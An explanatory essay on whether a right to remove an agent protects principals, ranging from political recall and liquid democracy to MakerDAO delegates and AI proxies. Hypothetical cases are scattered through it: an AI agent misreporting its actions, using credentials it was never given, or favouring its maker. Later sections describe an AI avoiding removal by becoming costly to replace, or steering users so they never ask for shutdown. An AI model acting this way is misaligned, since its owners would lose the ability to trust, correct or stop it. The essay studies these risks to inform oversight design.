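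Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and goals and always maximise expected value, which is not true of bakers or language models. They regard this as the easy case, and argue that unlimited delegation can only be harder to justify with an AI system whose goals are obscure. Usefully for Ines, she can limit the agent's reach without being able to assess its alignment or accuracy. A payment card with a $1,200 limit works just as well if she completely misunderstands the agent, though it also rules out a good purchase at $1,300.

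They also suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by letting the agent make repeated decisions and comparing the results with her own. This works best when the decisions are small and frequent, and it is the main argument for removal at set times. Ines can judge a flour-buying agent much better from three months of orders than from one bad batch of rolls, so if she reviews it every quarter, she is less likely to dismiss a good agent after a bad week. She would learn almost nothing about the choice of insurance from a quarterly review, because fifteen years may pass before she finds out whether the policy pays out.

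A review date need not take away her power to dismiss the agent sooner. In politics, some defenders of recall would even use it to make longer terms safe, since voters could remove a bad official before the next election. Voters' powers between elections matter more when terms are longer. Vandamme (2020), in *Can the Recall Improve Electoral Representation?*, likes the idea of combining recall with longer terms because popular officials could plan further ahead, but he finds no sign that places adopting recall usually lengthen terms.

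### Pledges, reasons and a jury

Recall for stated cause gives representatives wide discretion but lets voters remove them early for particular faults. Vandamme's version, in *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, is the Semi-Directed Mandate, named after interviews in which the researcher prepares some questions and leaves room for others. It would work like this:

1. Before the election, each party publishes a full programme and picks six to ten key proposals that it commits to carrying out if it governs. These appear on the ballot, which voters receive a few days early.
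2. Each voter chooses a party and then approves or rejects its key proposals. If she leaves a proposal unmarked, it counts as approved.
3. A proposal with more approvals than rejections becomes a mandate. If explicit rejections outnumber explicit approvals, the government may still carry it out but doesn't have to. If a majority of the party's voters reject it, the government may not.
4. In office, the government is free to act on everything else. If it could carry out a mandate and doesn't, it has to explain why in public.
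5. Citizens who think it has betrayed a key promise, or behaved corruptly, can collect signatures for a recall. The law could rule this out for the first two years.
6. If they collect enough, a jury of randomly chosen citizens hears both sides. It decides only whether there is reason to believe the accusation, and so whether a recall vote may go ahead.
7. The voters decide whether to remove the government, or the individual official if the complaint concerns one person. The ballot could list the main arguments on each side.

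Suppose 1,000 people vote for a party. On its proposal for free bus travel, 200 of them tick "approve", 250 tick "reject" and 550 tick nothing. The party may introduce free bus travel because 750 voters did not object, but nobody can recall it for failing to do so.

The scheme suits voters who pay little attention to politics. They find it hard to judge whether a government has managed the economy well, but they can usually find out whether it passed a law it had promised. If a government promised to invest, Vandamme would ask for evidence that it had done so, without waiting years for the results. But a government may neglect whatever the list leaves out, and voters may overlook any good work it does there.

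Vandamme also expects the list to discourage frivolous recalls by the opposition. A party that opposes free buses has little reason to start a recall over the lack of them, because the government might respond by introducing them. But a party that mainly wants to replace the government might take that risk. In a summary of *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, Vandamme acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme.

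### Recall for cause in Britain and Colombia

Britain allows a narrow form of recall for cause, in which a court or the House of Commons must first act against the member of parliament. The thresholds are low, according to McCall, McKay and Aitken in *Approaches to recall of elected representatives*. A suspension normally has to last only ten sitting days, and the seat becomes vacant if 10% of eligible voters then sign a petition. The member may stand again in the by-election.

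Recall petitions against British MPs have had varied results. The Commons suspended Ian Paisley for 30 days in 2018 because he had not declared visits that the Sri Lankan government paid for. Too few of his constituents signed the petition, so he kept his seat. The process cost £166,000, though the government had estimated at most £100,500. Margaret Ferrier lost her seat after 14.7% of voters signed, and she did not stand again. She had reported her own breach of Covid rules in October 2020, but the Commons did not suspend her until June 2023. Scott Benton, whom a newspaper had recorded offering to lobby for gambling companies, resigned while his petition was still open.

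Alistair Clark, a political scientist whom McCall and colleagues quote, describes the first stage as an "institutional check" that keeps out merely political complaints. It also spares voters from investigating. Voters in Rutherglen didn't have to work out whether Ferrier had broken the rules, only whether she should lose her seat for it. The drawback is that a British MP can break every election promise without risking recall.

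Colombia does allow recall over broken promises. Candidates for mayor or governor have to register a plan of government, and citizens can seek to recall a winner who doesn't carry it out. But they can also cite general dissatisfaction, as the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria* (2025) explains, so the plan limits them very little. One petition, in Santander de Quilichao, was called simply "Revocatoria Lucy Chao!!!", while another, from the town of Aguazul, accused the mayor of breaking commitments to the people.

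A 2018 study by Yanina Welp and Juan Pablo Milanese, which Vandamme cites in *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, found that at least 60% of those who started recalls in Colombia belonged to opposition parties. More recent official figures don't give the organisers' parties, but they do show how rarely the attempts succeed. According to the Gaceta del Congreso, citizens filed 144 requests in 2021 and 2022:

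| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Organisers withdrew | 42 |
| Authorities terminated the process | 40 |
| Authorities archived the request | 38 |
| Petition did not meet the requirements | 19 |
| Petition met the requirements | 5 |

Meeting the requirements leads only to a vote, so at most five of the 144 requests, or about 3%, could have removed anyone. Many of the terminations date from January 2023, probably because the organisers ran out of time. The mayors were then entering their last year in office, when Colombian law no longer allows recall.

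The current term, which began in 2024, looks similar. A petition in the town of Chiscas did not meet the legal requirements, according to *Resolución 024* (2026) of the Registraduría, the national civil registry. The Registraduría's *Resolución 049* (2025) closed the file on an attempt to recall the mayor of Jamundí. Its *Resolución 012 de 22 de abril de 2026* (2026) records that another organiser, who needed 5,043 signatures, gave up in April 2026 with none to count.

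These failures don't show that requiring a stated cause protects good mayors, because the obstacles were mostly procedural and would have stopped a justified recall too. The congressional report, which supports a new law, attributes the failures to unclear procedures, administrative obstacles, missing rules on funding and interference by the officials facing recall. The opposition's large share of the attempts is better evidence of how stated grounds work. When "dissatisfaction" counts as a ground, people who were dissatisfied before the mayor took office can still seek a recall.

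Another objection, from the Venice Commission, is that many countries' lists of grounds mix political complaints, such as neglecting the community, with accusations of bribery or other crimes. The commission thinks that courts should decide whether an official broke the law, and that voters are poorly placed to do so. Britain largely avoids this problem because a court or the House of Commons establishes the fault before anyone signs a recall petition. The objection is stronger against vague grounds like "incompetence", which no court has ruled on and most voters can't assess.

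### A stated-cause rule for an AI agent

Ines could write a similar rule for her agent, listing the faults for which she will remove it before its next review. The list should include the serious faults even if she can't detect all of them, because someone else might notice the ones she misses.

| Ground for removal | Evidence | Can Ines check it? |
|---|---|---|
| It spends over the limit or buys from a supplier she hasn't approved | Bank statements, invoices | Yes |
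| It misses a pledged deadline, such as renewing the insurance by 1 March | The insurer's confirmation | Yes |
| It uses an account or credential that she never gave it | The account's own access log | Usually, if she looks |
| Its report contradicts what it did | The report, set against invoices and bank records | Yes, where an outside record exists |
| It departs from a pledge without telling her why | Her messages | Yes |
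| It departs from a pledge for a bad reason | The reason, and the facts behind it | Only if she knows the subject |
| It favours a supplier that pays the company behind it | Contracts between the companies | No, but a regulator or journalist might |
| It gives incompetent advice | An expert's opinion of the advice | No |

The grounds near the top of the list resemble Vandamme's pledges, since Ines only has to compare what the agent promised with what happened. For hidden payments, she could borrow the British method and wait for a finding by a court or regulator. That would spare her an investigation she couldn't carry out, though Ferrier's case suggests she might wait years. Incompetent advice is the most important ground for someone buying insurance, but listing it does not help Ines detect it.

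The law already lets Ines dismiss the agent for no reason, but a list of reasons can still alert her to serious problems. The list is better used this way than as a limit on her power, because her agent doesn't need the protection that politicians do. Politicians face opponents who want their jobs and voters who would punish an unpopular but necessary decision. Ines's agent has no such opponents, and she bears the consequences of her own mistakes. If she discovers that the agent used an account it should not have used, she should remove it even if it has saved her money all year.

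Limits on removal make more sense when many people share an agent. If a bare majority of tenants could replace the city's housing system whenever it made unpopular decisions, whoever configured it would have a strong reason to favour the majority. Allowing removal only for stated faults would give newcomers some protection. But it would keep a bad system in place if nobody could prove one of those faults, so the city would also need regular reviews.

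The right to explain a departure is harder to transfer to AI agents. Suppose the agent spends $1,900 on flour in one order and tells Ines that a poor harvest is about to push prices up. If that is true, she should probably forgive it, and a rule that removed the agent automatically would lose her a good buyer. She can check the price in a month. Her task is harder if the agent renews her insurance with a different company from the one she named and says the old insurer has weak reserves. Unless she pays an insurance broker to look at the policy, she hears only from the agent, whereas Vandamme's jury would hear from the government's accusers before deciding whether its excuse was plausible.

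## The case for proxies that each person can withdraw at any time

If Ines doubts her agent's story about the old insurer's weak reserves, she can stop using the agent that afternoon. She doesn't have to prove that it misled her, persuade its other customers to leave, or wait for a review date. Supporters of revocable proxies want voters to have the same freedom. The Warsaw residents who wanted to remove their mayor failed because too few people voted. If her power had consisted of votes lent by residents, each of them could have withdrawn their own vote and left her slightly weaker the next day.

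A revocable proxy also avoids several problems with mandates and recall. A voter needn't write instructions, so she can give her proxy as much discretion as Burke wanted representatives to have. She needn't name a fault to withdraw her vote, so nobody has to decide whether the proxy broke a promise or had a good excuse. The proxy also has less to fear from political opponents, because she can lose only the votes of people who chose her. In Colombia, by contrast, most of the people who started recalls came from opposition parties.

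Proxies that each person can withdraw work only for authority that people can divide. Each person can have her own vote and her own AI assistant, but the residents of a town have to share one mayor.

### From Lewis Carroll to LiquidFeedback

Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, begin their history of the idea in 1884 with Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson proposed that candidates in elections with several winners could transfer votes they had received to other candidates, so politicians would decide where those votes went. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed letting citizens decide whether to vote on issues themselves or name someone to vote for them. He expected electronic communication to make this practical. Two years later James C. Miller imagined a computer-based system in which people could lend their votes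 on particular issues and take them back.

Bryan Ford's "delegative democracy" of 2002, which works much like liquid democracy today, let proxies pass on the votes they had received. According to Grossi and colleagues, a programmer known as "sayke" first used the name "liquid democracy" for a system that sorted knowledge and recommended votes, and it took on its present meaning around 2009. LiquidFeedback, a program for drafting and voting on proposals, then put the idea into practice.

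Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, describes the aim as getting close to direct democracy while allowing for people's limited time and attention. But people who lend their votes because they are too busy to follow every issue can't use the power to withdraw well unless they follow what their proxies do.

### How a vote moves

*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) explains how people lend their votes in LiquidFeedback. Suppose Nadia belongs to a large housing cooperative. She names Marta as her default proxy for everything, Ben for anything to do with money, and Sofia for a single proposal about the lift. When more than one choice applies, the software uses the most specific, so Sofia votes on Nadia's behalf on the lift even though it costs money. Nadia can set this up once and change it whenever she likes.

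Proxies can pass on the votes they are lent. *Votiverse* (2026), which describes a similar platform, gives the example of Alex, who lends his vote on finance to Beth, who has lent hers to Carlos. If only Carlos votes, his vote counts for three. Alex doesn't need to know any financial experts, because he can lend his vote to a friend who does.

Nadia can recall her vote, which ends the arrangement with that proxy, or she can act for herself on one issue. If she acts for herself, the software automatically suspends the proxy for that issue. In LiquidFeedback, where a proxy also uses the voter's weight to support arguments and draft proposals, a suspension can cover only part of an issue. If Nadia joins the debate about the lift but forgets to vote, Sofia loses Nadia's weight in the debate but still votes on her behalf at the end.

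The difference matters for people who find it hard to judge their proxies. Nadia needs only an opinion about the lift to suspend Sofia, so she can keep the decisions she understands and leave the others with her proxy without deciding whether the proxy is any good. To recall Ben, she has to judge him, which is hard because she chose him for knowing more about money than she does.

Grossi and Nitsche consider circular lending of votes harmless. If Marta and Ben lend each other their votes, whoever votes first casts both, and the other can still take their own vote back by voting. Some people set up such circles deliberately in case they forget to vote.

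### How much power a chain of proxies builds up

Critics worry that passing votes on will create proxies with enormous power. If 10,000 people stand behind one proxy in a chain, each lending to the next, the proxy could cast 10,001 votes. Grossi and Nitsche object that this count treats everyone else as silent. In their model, each person votes directly half the time, and a vote moves on only when its owner and everyone between her and the final proxy stay out. The probability that a vote from *d* steps away arrives is therefore

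0.5^d

A proxy who votes can expect to cast her own vote plus the sum of these probabilities for everyone behind her:

E[V] = 1 + Σ 0.5^(dᵢ)

With three people behind her in a chain, she can expect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 1.875 votes. If the same three people lend her their votes directly, she can expect 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2.5. With 10,000 people, she can expect about 2 votes if they form a chain and 5,001 if they all lend to her directly.

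If people vote directly with some other probability *p*, each step multiplies a vote's chance of arriving by 1 − *p*. A very long chain is worth about 1/*p* votes, while *k* direct lenders are worth 1 + *k*(1 − *p*).

| How often each person votes directly | Expected votes from a very long chain | Expected votes from 10,000 direct lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,901 |
| 10% | 10 | 9,001 |
| 50% | 2 | 5,001 |
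| 80% | 1.25 | 2,001 |

Grossi and Nitsche conclude that a limit on passing votes could backfire. If Nadia can't lend her vote to a friend who will pass it to someone better informed, she may lend it straight to the best-known person available, and others may do the same. On this view, the main danger is a famous proxy with thousands of direct lenders, and longer chains give more people a chance to interrupt that proxy.

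The argument is right about chains, but it depends on people interrupting them by voting themselves. Its proponents assume that everyone votes equally often, which they admit is unrealistic. If the people in the middle of a chain never vote, the proxy at the end gets every vote behind them, as the critics feared. The model also does nothing to reduce the power of the famous proxy. Even if her 10,000 lenders each vote half the time, she has about 5,000 more votes than anyone else.

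### When lending votes makes a group less accurate

People usually lend a vote to someone who knows more, but this may not improve the group's decisions, even if everybody chooses their proxy well. Suppose a cooperative has 101 members and one of two options is correct. One member is an expert who is right 80% of the time, and the other 100 are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. If they all vote, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because so many independent errors largely cancel out. If all 100 lend their votes to the expert, the cooperative is right only 80% of the time. As *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* explains, the group loses the lenders' independent information.

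Kahng and colleagues proved that no "local" rule for lending votes, under which each voter decides by looking only at the people she knows, avoids this problem everywhere. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) summarises their theorem that no such rule can be at least as accurate as direct voting in every network of acquaintances and more accurate in some. A voter who knows only that the expert is right more often than she is can't tell that 99 other people have noticed the same thing.

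Later results are more encouraging. Gilbert and colleagues report that Halpern and colleagues found delegation can improve on direct voting when everybody knows everybody else. Voters then have many possible proxies, so the votes can spread over many well-informed people. But real voters may delegate too much. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and their groups did worse than under ordinary majority voting.

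Gilbert and colleagues add a problem of timing. Suppose the ordinary members of a large online organisation are each right 60% of the time, whether a security audit is accurate or misleading. The organisation also has many specialists, who are each right 95% of the time when the audit is accurate and 35% when it is misleading. If the two kinds of audit are equally likely, a specialist is right 65% of the time on average, which gives members a reason to lend their votes to specialists. But after a misleading audit, most specialists will almost certainly vote the wrong way, so the organisation will be right only about half the time. If the ordinary members voted themselves, it would nearly always be right.

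In Gilbert and colleagues' model, nobody can change proxies once the news is out. Instant recall would help, but only if lenders realised that the audit was misleading when the specialists had not. It would help even less with the expert who holds 101 votes, because that problem comes from the lenders' combined choices and each lender can withdraw only her own vote. Each of the 100 lenders has a proxy who is better informed than she is, so no one has an obvious reason to withdraw, and one withdrawal would change almost nothing.

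### Proxies that are AI systems

The most ambitious version of this idea gives everyone an AI proxy. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine software that learns a citizen's political views and eventually votes on her behalf. It votes without asking when her past choices make her position clear, and otherwise asks her. It can also guess how she would answer a new question and check the guess with her. Her corrections show her how reliable it is and help it work out how often to consult her, and she can set that frequency herself.

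Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, wants to use such proxies to bring back direct democracy. Every citizen would have one AI delegate, which would read each proposed law and vote on it according to its owner's preferences. The owner would decide how much freedom the delegate has and when to step in herself. Lavi accepts that somebody powerful would have to build the system and then give up power to it, and calls this the most pressing worry.

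In both proposals the owner mostly controls the proxy by stepping in on particular questions, as Nadia does when she votes on the lift. Dismissing it altogether would take some engineering. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that names its issuer, Alice, and is tied to one agent. In the example, the agent may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. Alice can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Zhang and Xu would also have users authorise each task separately, so Alice could let an agent trade but do nothing else in her account. A political version could let the agent vote on transport and leave immigration to her.

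An AI proxy has some advantages over a human one because it can read every proposal and ask its owner a question at any hour, and dismissing it ruins no one's career. But Schneier and Sanders warn that it might misread its owner, favour the company that built it, or get hacked. They also fear that people who let AI argue politics for them will stop forming their own views and start believing the proxy's account of what they think. This last risk is the most serious for revocation, because a person who has adopted her proxy's version of her opinions will always think it represents her accurately.

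### Eight users out of 91

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in debates for their users, gives some early evidence about how people supervise such proxies. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

1. The agent interviews its user and writes what it learns in a profile that she can read and edit.
2. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it thinks it knows her views well enough.
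3. In each debate it writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the statements on which the group might agree, and may propose one itself.
4. She can rewrite or withdraw the opinion at any time, or tell the agent what to fix. The site then recalculates the group's position.
5. Once a week the site emails her about one thing her agent has done. It picks the action that another AI model considers most likely to misrepresent her.

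By the time of the study, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had ever revised one. Revising was easy, since the email linked straight to the page for making changes.

The opinions give some reason to doubt that the agents represented everyone well, though the other 83 may have been satisfied. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote by themselves had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same debate, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with the same words, although nearly all of those agents had a substantial profile to work from. The similarity comparison is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people willing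 to sit through an interview may have more distinctive views.

Of the few users who complained to their agents, some thought the agent had made their views too absolute, and one changed "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Others wanted it to add a second option it had left out. One could not understand the text written in her name and asked for something simpler. Users can spot these faults without expertise because they know their own views. If more than 90% of users never correct an agent about their own opinions, they seem unlikely to notice when it has chosen the wrong insurance.

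Correcting one opinion also didn't change the agent's earlier contributions to similar debates. The agent usually updated the user's profile, and its later opinions could reflect the change, but she had to find and edit each earlier contribution herself. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the agent's activity, so the users who benefit most from an agent have the most to correct.

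Low and colleagues don't report how many users dismissed their agent, which is a bigger step than revising an opinion. The stakes were also low, because no government was going to act on the results. People would probably read the weekly email if their AI proxy could raise their taxes.

### Lending in 18 online organisations

The best evidence on decisions involving money comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are online organisations run on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Members usually have one vote for each token they own. Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals.

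On average, members had lent 17% of the tokens to delegates. Hall's summary, *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, reports that the average delegate took part in only 33% of votes. (The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in this industry and which Hall advises, published the summary.) A missed vote is among the easiest failings to detect, because the blockchain records who voted. Lenders could have moved their tokens to someone who voted, but many evidently hadn't. Some of these delegates may have held only a few tokens from a friend, though, in which case neither had much reason to bother.

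Members lent more tokens to delegates who voted more often, and small holders were more likely to lend than large ones. But the members who lent tended to be those who already voted often, so delegation mainly gave active members another option and did little to bring in passive ones. *Liquid Democracy* (Hall, 2025) reports that websites that helped members find and compare delegates increased delegation by roughly 25%.

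The tokens that members did lend went disproportionately to a few popular delegates, and Hall warns that these "superdelegates" could undo the organisations' decentralisation if voters don't watch them closely. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) concludes that letting members switch delegates easily leaves the delegates' authority more open to challenge, but doesn't by itself stop votes from concentrating with a few of them. An organisation may have thousands of registered delegates while a handful hold most of the lent votes.

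Germany's Pirate Party had the same worry when it adopted LiquidFeedback. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2021) looked for "super-voters" on the party's platform, then the largest of its kind, in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*. They found that these voters could in theory have changed many results but in practice often voted with the majority. Kling and colleagues consider this a wise use of power that made the system more stable.

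That is reassuring about the Pirates but is weak evidence about revocation. The super-voters may have held back because they feared losing their borrowed votes, or they may have agreed with most of the party. If they agreed, nobody learned how lenders would have responded to a super-voter who used her power against them.

### MakerDAO and the price of its token

MakerDAO is the main evidence that people who lend their votes do punish bad proxies. It works somewhat like a bank. Customers borrow its digital currency, DAI, against collateral, and the owners of another token, MKR, vote on interest rates, fees and budgets. An MKR owner can lend her votes to a delegate by locking her tokens in a contract with him, and she can unlock them at any time. Each contract expires after a year, and the delegate then has to open a new one and attract MKR owners again, so he can't indefinitely keep the votes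 of an owner who has forgotten about him.

Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, followed 280 proposals and 179 delegates from October 2021 to October 2023. They used the price of MKR to judge which votes were correct. For each proposal, they found the day on which one side had effectively won and checked whether the token did better or worse that day than expected given the wider cryptocurrency market. If a proposal passed and the token did better, they counted the proposal as good for MKR owners and a "yes" vote as correct. If it passed and the token did worse, they counted a "no" vote as correct.

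In November 2021, for example, delegates voted on eliminating the fee for swapping between DAI and another digital dollar. "Yes" votes passed the threshold on 3 November, and MKR rose 13.6% more than the market predicted, so "yes" counted as correct. An MKR owner with no opinion about swap fees could look up how her delegate had voted and what happened to the value of her MKR.

A one-standard-deviation increase (45 percentage points) in a delegate's share of correct votes was associated with an extra 1.5 points of growth in the tokens lent to him over the next 30 days. In a later version of the study, presented in May 2025, Fan and colleagues put the figure at 1.4 points, or 30% of average growth. The records include 666 new loans and 483 withdrawals, so at least some lenders were using their power to withdraw.

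Voting more correctly does attract more tokens, but the effect is small. MakerDAO paid delegates who disclosed their identities up to $12,000 a month, depending on how many tokens they had attracted and how reliably they voted and explained their votes. A delegate with the average number of tokens and perfect attendance would earn about $8,100 a month. The extra tokens from voting more correctly on one date would add about $58 a month. Doing so on all four of the dates on which delegates typically voted each month would add about $236. In at least half of cases, the number of tokens lent to a delegate didn't change over the next 30 days.

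The measure of correctness has problems too. Charoenwong (2025), in *Discussion of "Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?"*, questions the figure that delegates were correct only 44% of the time. The delegates may have been worse than a coin toss, or the price on a single day may be a poor guide to whether a proposal was any good. Fan and colleagues checked their classification against the tone of members' discussions and found only a loose correlation of 30%. The main result may also have another explanation. Delegates voted "yes" 82% of the time, so many of their correct votes probably fell on days when the token was doing well, and some owners may have lent more tokens because they were pleased with the price.

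Still, several differences could explain why lenders in MakerDAO seem to have responded to performance more than Habermolt's users did. The lenders had money at stake, and delegates' votes were public. Many lenders were also unlike ordinary voters. Charoenwong notes that large holders, including professional investment firms, owned more than 81% of MKR. The average delegate had only about four lenders, some of whom may have known a lot about lending markets.

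The price is probably the most important difference. An owner can use it to judge a technical decision roughly within a day or two, without studying the decision itself. She still needs to look, and the price may be wrong, but she no longer has to rely on the delegate's account of his own work. Ines can make a similar check when her agent buys flour, by comparing what it paid with what other bakeries pay. But a citizen whose AI proxy votes on immigration has no daily price she can use to judge whether it voted well.

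Even a visible record can make lenders careless. Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026), in *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*, model what happens when watching a delegate takes effort. A new delegate works hard to build a reputation. As it improves, lenders gain less from checking on him, so they check less, and he can steal from the organisation more easily. A delegate who plans to steal may work harder at first than an honest one, because he needs the lenders to stop watching. In 31 real organisations, the researchers found 15 attempts by delegates to drain the funds.

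## The case that a right of removal is empty without the ability to judge

A token holder who stops watching her delegate still has the right to remove that delegate, as did the lenders whose delegates tried to drain the funds. Sceptics about the right of removal think most principals who depend on a better-informed agent are in this position. These principals can remove the agent but can't tell when they should, so the agent acts much as it would if it couldn't be removed.

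### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Similarly, an outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished usually has to accept it.

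In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so neither of them would pick blindly. Each investigates and learns either everything or nothing. If the principal learns the facts, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it will probably do her some good and any other choice might be disastrous. If neither learns anything, they choose no project.

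Suppose the principal knows the facts 10% of the time and the agent 90% of the time. The chance that he knows and she doesn't is 0.9 × 0.9, so she approves a proposal she can't assess in 81% of cases. If she gave him the right to decide, the results would hardly change:

| Result | Principal has the right to decide | Agent has the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's favourite project | 81% | 90% |
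| The principal's favourite project | 10% | 1% |
| No project | 9% | 9% |

Who has the right matters only when both know the facts, which happens 9% of the time. If her favourite is worth $100 to her and his is worth $50 to her on average, she can expect $50.50 with the right and $46 without it. The benefit may be less than $4.50, because this calculation assumes that both work equally hard whoever has the right. Aghion and Tirole argue that an agent investigates harder when nobody can overrule him, so a principal sometimes does better by giving the right away.

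They also find that agents gain real authority when the principal supervises many of them or has to decide quickly. Both are likely with AI agents. A manager might oversee thirty of them, each asking for approval several times an hour. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system can acquire real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even while the managers still sign off on everything. For example, when a manager picks one of three suppliers from an AI system's shortlist, the system may have already ruled out forty others.

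The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can overrule a single decision. Removal is less precise, since Ines can't use it to reject one clause of an insurance policy without also losing the agent that buys her flour. If a veto changes so little when its holder lacks the facts, a right of removal may well change less.

### Institutions that depend on AI

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a similar loss of control across whole societies, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over the work. No AI system has to seize power or suddenly become far more capable for this to happen. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how it would happen. Companies replace their workers and then the people who make economic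 decisions. AI-generated content changes the culture, and may exploit people's weaknesses. AI comes to run a state that works efficiently without its citizens taking part. The institutions slowly stop serving people, and this is effectively irreversible.

A formal right to remove an AI system could survive the loss of the ability to judge it. Suppose a city uses an AI system to sort housing applications. In the first year, the housing officers it replaced still work for the city and can spot a strange decision. Ten years later they have retired, the software's suppliers have helped rewrite the rules, and councillors ask another AI system whether to keep this one. The council can still vote to cancel the contract at any meeting. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this kind of decline. In its account, institutions get worse at making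 such judgements each time a decision bypasses people, until people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge what AI systems decide.

Competition could make it hard to opt out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how chatbot use can disempower people, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone. Those teams may win if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully. A city that kept its housing officers as a check on the software would have to explain the extra cost to its taxpayers every year.

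Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only the reactions that make matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and organised resistance, which have changed the course of many earlier technologies. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. Tenants who thought the housing system was cheating them would probably protest loudly. But Jedlička also stresses that people react to their interpretation of events, and gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to. The customers had a right to withdraw their money, and they destroyed the bank by all using it at once. Tenants who misjudge a housing system might likewise bring down a fair one, or fail to protest against an unfair one.

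Another objection is that losing control of decisions may not matter. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems with the right goals could make better decisions than people do and might increase people's effective control. It also argues that people could deal with problems as they emerge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Most tenants care more about getting a fair place on the list than about who draws it up. Aghion and Tirole's model supports the point, because the closer the agent's favourite project is to the principal's, the less the principal loses by approving it blindly. But people can deal with problems as they emerge only if somebody notices them.

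*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. The council's unused vote is one way to restore that influence, but whether it is realistic depends on how well the councillors would have to judge the system before a vote to remove it made sense.

### How good a judge the principal has to be

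Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ines's agent is bad. A bad agent will cost her $100 over the coming year, and a good one will cost her nothing. Replacing the agent costs $10 in time and trouble, and the new one also has a 20% chance of being bad.

If she has no information about her agent, she can expect to lose 0.2 × $100 = $20 by keeping it. Replacing it would cost her $10, and she could expect to lose the same $20 with the new agent, for a total of $30. She should keep it, so the right to replace it is worth nothing to her this year.

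Now suppose she gets a sign of whether the agent is good or bad, and the sign is right 90% of the time in either case. Among 100 people in her position, 20 have a bad agent, and 18 of them get a warning. The other 80 have a good agent, and 8 of them get a false alarm. If all 26 replace their agents at an expected cost of $30 each, they spend $780 and avoid $1,800 in losses. The group saves $1,020, so the right of removal is worth $10.20 to each of the 100.

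A less accurate sign produces more false alarms and misses more bad agents. If it is right with probability *q*, the chance that an agent is bad after a warning is

0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q))

Replacing an agent costs $30 in expectation, so it makes sense only if the chance that the present one is bad is above 30%. Setting the expression above 0.3 and rearranging gives

0.2q > 0.3(0.8 − 0.6q)

0.38q > 0.24

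q > 0.63

If the sign is right less than about 63% of the time, Ines should keep her agent even after a warning, so the warning can't affect what she does and the right is again worth nothing. Being slightly better than chance is therefore not enough. When the sign is right 60% of the time, only 27% of the agents it flags are bad, and if Ines replaced her agent after every warning, she would be $1.20 worse off on average than if she never replaced it.

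The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of switching:

| Accuracy of the sign | Value of the right if switching is free | If switching costs $10 | If switching costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $3.20 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $6.40 | $2.60 | $0 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $6.40 | $0 |
| 90% | $12.80 | $10.20 | $0 |
| 100% | $16.00 | $14.00 | $6.00 |

If switching agents is free, any sign that the current one should be replaced is useful as long as it is right more than half the time. If switching costs $50, the sign has to be right slightly more than 90% of the time. An agent can therefore avoid removal by becoming expensive to replace, even if it hides nothing.

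Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions for keeping control of an AI system by shutting it down. The system must shut down when the human asks. The human must be "vigilant", meaning she asks whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off without it. And shutting it down must not leave her worse off than a neutral starting point. They add the last condition because an indispensable system could be fully obedient and still never be asked to shut down. They prove that a system that meets all three conditions will not harm her on average. Obedience alone guarantees much less. For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might always stop when asked, but steer the conversation so that its user never asks.

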